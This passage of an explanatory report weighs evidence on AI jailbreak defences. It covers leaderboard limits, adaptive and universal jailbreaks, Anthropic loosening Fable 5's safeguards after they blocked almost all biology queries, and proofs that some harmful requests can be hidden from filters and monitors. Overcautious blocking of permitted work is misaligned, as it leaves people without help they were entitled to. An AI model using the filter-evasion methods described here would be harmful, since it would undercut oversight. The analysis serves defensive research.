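*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls the result "a floor, not a clean bill of health". Simple, widely known methods can break a system that fails, but a system that passes may still be vulnerable, partly because a random sample can miss rare successes. If 0.3% of all combinations worked on Fable 5, a random sample of 1,000 would still contain no working ones about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). With 100 million combinations, 0.3% is 300,000. The expert-guided tests make so many successes less likely, but they can't rule out a smaller number. The "over $14,000" is also a lower bound, and doesn't mean that anyone broke the models for that price.

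A more important gap is that Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses. A wide margin has most trouble with these attacks because the attacker can keep adjusting the wording until the score falls below the threshold. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, so one existed even though FAR.AI's count for that model was zero. Gray Swan's tests also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, though the article doesn't say how Fable models did on this measure.

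It's also unclear how much the classifiers contributed to the result. FAR.AI attacked complete systems, in which a jailbreak can fail because the model refuses, because a classifier flags the request, or because the weaker model refuses after a fallback. Separating these causes would require repeating the test with each layer switched off, which only the developers can do.

The older Opus 4.8 had a narrower margin than Fable 5, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on it either. The wide margin may well have made Fable 5 harder to break, but this test was too easy for both models to show a difference. The test also doesn't measure how many harmless requests the wide margin blocked. The leaderboard ranks models by the price of breaking them, so a system that refused every request would share first place.

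### How Anthropic narrowed the margin

In August, Anthropic began to narrow Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months while Anthropic built a more precise classifier.

The company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe the harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data. In its tests, this reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork should now mostly reach Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional drug development.

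If the new classifier catches everything the old one was right to catch, at least 85% of the earlier fallbacks in these tests were unnecessary. The company says it checked that the classifier still generally reacts to harmful and dual-use research, but it did not publish recall figures from before and after the change, so the 85% could include some harmful requests that now get through. The update does suggest that training a classifier on a more detailed list can replace some of the safety margin. Moving the threshold alone would have let through more harmful requests along with the harmless ones.

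On 1 September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1. According to its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic kept a wide safety margin in cybersecurity because the new model is even better at hacking than Fable 5. The *System Card* reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but the classifiers still flag requests more readily than those on Opus 5. The biology safeguards are the same as on Fable 5.

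Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports a 60% reduction in cybersecurity false positives. Part of the reduction comes from a change of policy. Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, though not to write exploits for them, so the classifier no longer has to make the distinction that was so hard to draw from the text of a request. The 60% therefore doesn't measure how much better the classifier became at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, because some of the requests it used to block are now allowed.

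The published figures are all relative, and Anthropic's main public documents on Fable 5's safeguards give no absolute false positive rate. A 60% reduction could mean that the share of harmless requests flagged fell from 5% to 2%, or from 0.5% to 0.2%, and a programmer would have a very different experience in each case.

### Grading a narrow and a general bypass

The dispute in June was partly about how serious one bypass was, and at that point the industry had no common scale. Anthropic proposed one in July. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a similar draft for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes its four components, each scored from 0 to 3:

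| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of attack, without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Needs constant steering by an expert | A novice can use it to automate an attack |
| Ease of discovery | Needs a lot of money, special access or infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

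The scores add up to a rating from low to critical, but capability gain limits how much the other three can change it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the bypass Amazon reported would score 0 for capability gain, because other models could do the same work. It could score high for ease of deployment and discovery and still get a low rating. A developer still can't ignore a problem that scores 0, but ordinary security procedures should be enough to handle it.

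A universal jailbreak that unlocked all of Fable 5's hacking skills would score 3 for both capability gain and scope. How close it came to the top rating would then depend on how hard it was to find and use. A jailbreak that took an expert team months to find would rate lower than one posted on a forum, which fits Anthropic's aim of making such attacks require more effort.

FAR.AI's results don't translate directly into these ratings. Its 75% rule measures how many requests a jailbreak works on, which is closest to scope. But a jailbreak can work on every request and still provide only information available elsewhere. The forum's draft would also count breadth across different kinds of cyberattack, while FAR.AI treats cyber threats as a single domain.

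Capability gain, the most influential score, is also the easiest to dispute because it depends on what other models can do at the time. The same bypass gets a lower score once competitors catch up. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it in December 2021 would have been severe, but one that finds it today adds nothing because every scanner detects it. A developer that wants to play down a bypass therefore has a reason to look for other models that can do the same. Some of the models graded under the draft would belong to the companies that wrote it. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then.

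## What can be proved about a filter's coverage

Tests like FAR.AI's cover only the attacks that somebody tried, while a proof can also cover attacks that nobody has thought of, as long as its assumptions hold. Researchers have proved that some filters must miss certain harmful prompts, and that one kind of filter is guaranteed to catch certain others.

### Prompts that no fast filter can recognise

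Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some models, no prompt filter can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. The theorem has four conditions:

1. The filter runs much faster than the model.
2. The filter has no access to the model's internals, although its developers may try out prompts on the model while they train it.
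3. Harmless prompts vary widely, and the filter has to let nearly all of them through.
4. Time-lock puzzles exist.

A time-lock puzzle is a locked message that takes little work to create but a set amount of work to open, even with many computers working in parallel. The proof uses one that Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996. The solver repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping only the remainder after division by the product of two secret primes. If the primes are 7 and 11, the product is 77. Starting from 2, ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. Someone who knows the primes can skip most of these steps. They divide 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, keep the remainder of 4, and compute 2⁴ = 16. Real puzzles use enormous primes and far more squarings, and nobody has found a way to skip ahead without knowing the primes. Cryptographers have relied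 for decades on the unproven assumption that no such way exists.

The proof also relies on the fact that language models choose each token partly at random, using a string of random numbers. The attacker replaces these numbers with a locked request, which looks just as random, and generates a prompt that reads like any harmless one. The model recovers the numbers from the prompt, opens the lock and answers the request. A filter could also recover the numbers, but it doesn't have enough time to find out whether they contain a request.

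Such a filter has to treat harmless prompts and hidden harmful ones almost identically. If it flags 1% of the harmless prompts, it also flags about 1% of the hidden harmful ones, and it can't raise its recall on the harmful ones without raising its false positive rate by about as much.

Ball and colleagues also prove versions of this result for stronger filters, including ones that run longer than the model. These versions use ordinary encryption instead of time-lock puzzles, but the model needs a key to decrypt the attacker's messages, so it is in effect working with the attacker.

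Another theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them. It relies on watermarks, which are hidden marks in a model's text that let its developer recognise the text later. If a watermark would survive the filter's edits, a hidden request can survive them too. Small corrections may therefore not remove the request. No known watermark survives every possible edit, so a filter that thoroughly rewrote each prompt might still destroy the hidden request, perhaps along with some of what the user meant.

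### Answers whose harm is hard to recognise

In the theorem on prompt filters, the model responds to a hidden request with an undisguised harmful answer. A classifier that reads answers could still catch it, unless the request also asked the model to disguise its answer.

Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem for output filters, which see both the prompt and the answer. It uses a "harmfulness oracle", a hypothetical function that gives every answer its true harm score and that neither the model nor the filter can consult. For any model whose answers vary enough, they construct a second model and an oracle that rates the second model's answers as harmful, yet no efficient filter can tell those answers from the first model's. This holds even for a filter that runs longer than the model, because the model only has to create a puzzle, while the oracle solves it.

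This works only if the filter cannot compute the oracle. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that an oracle anyone could compute would itself be a filter. Ball and colleagues likewise say that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their example of a difficult case is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

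The theorem is therefore less relevant to the misuse that most classifiers in the earlier sections are meant to prevent. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs an answer they can read and follow, and a specialist could usually recognise that answer as dangerous. The theorem is more relevant when a model gives advice whose consequences appear only later. But Ball and colleagues construct the definition of harm along with the model, so they don't show that real-world harm is ever hidden this well.

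### What does not follow

The model in the proof is contrived, as Ball and colleagues acknowledge. It contains a routine that checks every prompt for a locked request, unlocks any it finds and compares the result with a list of harmful requests. The researchers can add this routine to any model, and the altered model still answers nearly all harmless prompts exactly as before, so ordinary testing probably wouldn't reveal the routine. But nobody has shown that training produces such a routine by accident.

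Ball and colleagues give two reasons for taking the result seriously anyway. One is that weaknesses that once seemed contrived have later caused real losses. In 2016, an attacker stole over $60 million through the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum by using a flaw that had looked like a theoretical edge case. That example doesn't show that the weakness they describe will also matter in practice.

*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the paper, gives the other reason. An outside body may have to filter models that it can't inspect, so its filter should work for every model, and a single exception proves that it doesn't. This is a good argument against relying on one external filter for models that nobody trusts. A company that protects its own model has an easier task, because its filter only needs to work for that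 model.

The 2026 paper concludes that government auditors should have access to models' internals, such as their weights. The theorem partly supports this, because an auditor who sees only prompts and answers can't rule out a hidden routine. But it doesn't show that an auditor with the weights would find one.

The theorem rules out perfect coverage for some models, but it does not give a miss rate for real traffic, so it cannot be used to estimate the coverage of Llama Guard 3 or OpenAI's monitor. A filter that cannot recognise the harmful prompts in the proof could still catch every harmful prompt that users send. Another filter could miss half of all ordinary harmful prompts for reasons unrelated to cryptography.

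The theorem also leaves unclear how much faster than the model a filter has to be for the result to apply. The formal version covers filters that need well under tᵋ steps, where t is roughly the number of steps needed to open the puzzle and ε is an unspecified number between 0 and 1. If t is a trillion, the limit is about 63 billion steps (a sixteenth of t) when ε is 0.9, but only a million steps (a millionth of t) when ε is 0.5. Ball and colleagues note that Llama Guard 4 has only about 12 billion parameters and that models like GPT-5 are much larger. That is a real difference in computing power, but we can't tell from the theorem whether it is large enough.

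Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that later work demonstrated a gap of this kind in the filters of deployed chatbots. The earlier results on encoded text also suggest such a gap, since Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard missed nearly all the prompts written in cipher.

A service could close the gap by using a filter as capable as the model. Ball and colleagues object that the filter would need checking too, and that its developers might as well use it in place of the model. The objection seems strongest when nobody trusts the model. A company that generally trusts its model but worries about its users could run a second copy as a filter, which would roughly double the computation. A gate is usually the weakest classifier in a system, so the theorem most plausibly applies to it.

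### Whether the exception favours probes

The theorem doesn't cover a classifier that reads the protected model's own internal states, as activation probes do. Ball and colleagues don't prove that probes can succeed where separate guards must fail. That claim is an inference from the theorem's conditions.

There is a good argument that a probe doesn't need to open a locked request if the model does. The probe's input is the states that the model has already computed. If the model opens the request in order to answer it, the opened request has to be somewhere in those states from then on. The cipher experiment by He et al. fits this argument, since their probe became useful only after they had trained the model to read the ciphers.

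But a probe can fail to find information that is present in a model's states. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum, and the model could store the request in a form that no weighted sum would reveal. A model built to deceive its monitors, like the one in the proof, could presumably use such a form to evade the probe. If the model works out the request while it is writing, a probe that reads only the prompt's last token runs too early to detect it, but one that scores every token of the answer, like Anthropic's, has a chance to catch it.

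The theorem therefore rules out complete coverage for fast external filters on some models, but leaves open whether a probe could achieve it. It gives no reason to expect any particular probe to do better than a guard model on real prompts. Only measurements can show whether one does, and the probes Google tested still missed many reworded requests.

### A guarantee against added tokens

Some guarantees are possible if the attacker can change the prompt only in limited ways. One well-known type of attack adds a string of tokens, often gibberish, to a harmful prompt so that a classifier passes it. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence called erase-and-check that is certain to undo such an attack if the string is short enough.

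The defence needs an ordinary safety filter. It runs the filter on the prompt as received, then deletes the last token and runs the filter again, then deletes the last two, and so on up to a chosen limit. If the filter flags any of these versions, the defence flags the prompt. Suppose that an attacker adds 12 tokens to the end of a harmful prompt and the limit is 20. The version with 12 tokens deleted is the original harmful prompt, so if the filter recognises the original, the defence is certain to flag the attack. The same reasoning gives a guarantee for a whole set of prompts:

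**Recall on prompts with added tokens ≥ the filter's recall on the original prompts**

The guarantee holds regardless of how the attacker chose the tokens or how much computing power they had. Measuring it doesn't require running any attacks, only testing the filter's recall on ordinary harmful prompts. That recall was 92% when Kumar and colleagues used Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% with a small classifier based on the language model DistilBERT. The 100% comes from 120 test prompts, so a true miss rate of up to about 2.5% is still plausible. Without the defence, 12 added tokens were enough to reduce the small classifier's recall to zero.

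The guarantee depends on flagging a prompt if even one of its versions is flagged. Kumar and colleagues show that if the defence required a majority of versions to be flagged, a limit of 20 deletions could guarantee detection for at most 10 added tokens.

The number of versions grows quickly if the added tokens can be anywhere in the prompt. To cover a single block of tokens, the defence has to try deleting every possible block. If the attacker can scatter the tokens, it has to try every possible combination. For up to 3 scattered tokens in a prompt of 100, the number of versions is:

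**1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 = 166,751**

These are the prompt itself and the versions with one, two and three tokens deleted. The table compares the three cases for a prompt of 100 tokens. The times again assume that the checks run one after another at 29 milliseconds each, as for Llama Guard 3 8B. The last column assumes each check has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm.

| Added tokens covered | Filter calls | Time | Harmless prompts flagged |
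|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 at the end | 21 | 0.6 seconds | 2.1% |
| One block of up to 20, anywhere | 1,811 | 53 seconds | 84% |
| Up to 3, scattered anywhere | 166,751 | 81 minutes | Nearly 100% |

With up to 6 scattered tokens, the number of calls rises to about 1.3 billion. Running many checks at once would save time, but not enough to make this practical. Covering 6 scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt, even with the small classifier and harmless prompts averaging only about 14 tokens.

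More checks mean more chances for a false alarm, as with guards that check every token, but the errors are correlated, so the real increase is smaller than in the table. Deleting tokens can also make a harmless prompt look more harmful. For example, deleting the end of "How do I kill a Python process?" leaves "How do I kill a".

In tests where the defence covered up to 20 tokens at the end of a prompt, it wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 2% with the small classifier. Llama 2 did noticeably worse when the defence also had to check deletions in the middle. The small classifier did not, probably because its training data included shortened harmless prompts labelled as safe. ChatGPT wrote all the harmless prompts, though, on subjects such as solar energy and the life of Marie Curie. Harmless prompts that contain alarming words would probably cause more false alarms.

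Kumar and colleagues also tested faster versions of the defence that give up the guarantee. One, which checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts, caught more than 90% of the attacks and took about 0.03 seconds per prompt. Another, which repeatedly deletes the token whose removal most raises the harm score, caught over 94%. The attacks targeted the classifier without the defence, so an attacker who knew about the defence might do better.

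The full guarantee covers only added tokens, and only up to the chosen limit. It doesn't apply if the attacker rewords the request, translates it or replaces letters, because deleting tokens then can't recover the original. The guarantee is also limited by the filter's accuracy. If the filter recognises only half of the harmful prompts of some type, the guarantee for that type is 50%.

Erase-and-check doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem because Kumar and colleagues restrict how the attacker can change the prompt, while Ball and colleagues let the attacker write an entirely new one.

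### Checking a classifier's last step

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to prove properties of the classifiers themselves. They trained three toxicity classifiers, based on the language models BERT and GPT-2 and the newer, larger Llama 3.1 8B. Each turns a text into a long list of numbers. Its last step, like a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of these numbers, adds a constant and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

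Proving anything about all the texts people could write is very hard, so Kezins and colleagues looked instead at the lists of numbers that represent texts. They ran 10,000 toxic texts from the ToxiGen dataset through each classifier and drew a box around the resulting points. The box sets a lower and an upper limit for each number, after a rotation that makes it fit the data more closely. It is certified if every point in it scores above the threshold, including points that match none of the 10,000 texts.

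Nobody has to check the points one by one. The last step is a weighted sum, so the lowest total in the box is at one of its corners:

**Lowest total = constant + sum of the smaller of (weight × lower limit) and (weight × upper limit) for each number**

Suppose there are only two numbers, with weights 2 and −1, and the constant is 1. Four toxic texts are at (1, 2), (3, 2), (2, 0) and (2, 4). Their totals are 1, 5, 5 and 1, so a classifier that flags everything above 0 catches all four. The box around them runs from 1 to 3 and from 0 to 4. The lowest total in the box is 2 − 4 + 1 = −1, at the corner (1, 4). The box therefore contains a hole, a place where the classifier would label a text safe, even though it classified every known text correctly.

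Kezins and colleagues found a hole in every arrangement of boxes they tried, whether one large box or several smaller ones, for all three classifiers and at both thresholds. One threshold gave the best balance of misses and false alarms on the test texts, and the other was low enough to catch all the toxic ones.

Some of the holes contain actual toxic texts. Each classifier gave some of the 10,000 toxic texts a very low score, with minimums of 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama. A single box around all the texts includes these misses, so it must contain a hole. Test scores can still look good because a test on 100 toxic texts can easily include none of the worst cases. Some of the misses may be debatable. In one of the two missed exchanges that the paper prints, the prompt is toxic but the reply is innocuous.

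Other holes may be in the right place. The published figures imply that GPT-2's single box also contained at least 44% of the harmless test texts, and a classifier with no holes in that box would wrongly flag all of them. Llama's box contained only 23% of new toxic texts, so even certifying it would have guaranteed little about the rest.

### What 90%, 80% and 55% mean

The boxes gave only a yes or no, so Kezins and colleagues also described the toxic texts with bell-shaped clouds, which are dense where many texts lie and thin out towards the edges. They then calculated the share of each cloud that scores above the threshold. If a cloud's scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, about 84% of the cloud is above a threshold of 0, and about 98% is above a threshold of −2.

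The table gives these shares, along with results on 100 toxic and 100 harmless test texts. The false positive rates follow from the published precision and recall.

| Classifier | Recall, balanced threshold | False positive rate, balanced threshold | Share of cloud flagged, balanced threshold | Share of cloud flagged, low threshold | False positive rate, low threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 85% | 25% | 90% | 98% | 83% |
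| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 3% | 80% | 80% | 3% |
| BERT | 86% | 6% | 55% | 100% | 59% |

The paper calls the shares certified coverage, though they describe the fitted clouds and not harmful texts in general. The calculation is exact for a given cloud, but no proof can show whether the cloud resembles the texts.

Some of the clouds seem to fit badly. Llama caught all 100 toxic test texts, which come from the same dataset as the 10,000. If it caught only 80% of such texts, the chance of catching all 100 would be about 2 in 10 billion. The 80% therefore probably reflects the cloud's poor fit more than the classifier's performance. Llama's lists of numbers are so long that Kezins and colleagues had to use a simpler kind of cloud, which ignores how the numbers vary together. BERT's 55% is also well below its recall of 86%. The paper gives the classifiers' lowest scores but not how many of the 10,000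 texts each one missed, which would have been a more direct check.

The differences between the classifiers are hard to interpret for the same reason. GPT-2 had the highest share at the balanced threshold, although it was the worst of the three at separating toxic texts from harmless ones. The classifiers also differed in the number and type of clouds.

BERT's rise from 55% to 100% is much less impressive once false alarms are included, because a classifier that flagged everything would get a perfect certificate. At the low threshold, BERT flagged 59 of the 100 harmless texts, and GPT-2 flagged 83.

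The method takes very little computation, works on a finished classifier without retraining, and can reveal weak spots without anyone having to write an attack. But a hole is a list of numbers that Kezins and colleagues can't turn back into text, so they can't show that anyone could write a prompt that lands in the hole.

The proof also covers only the classifier's last step. It assumes that the earlier steps have already turned a harmful text into numbers inside the region. If the classifier can't decode a cipher, an encoded request may end up far from the toxic texts used to draw the region, and even a region with no holes would not catch it.
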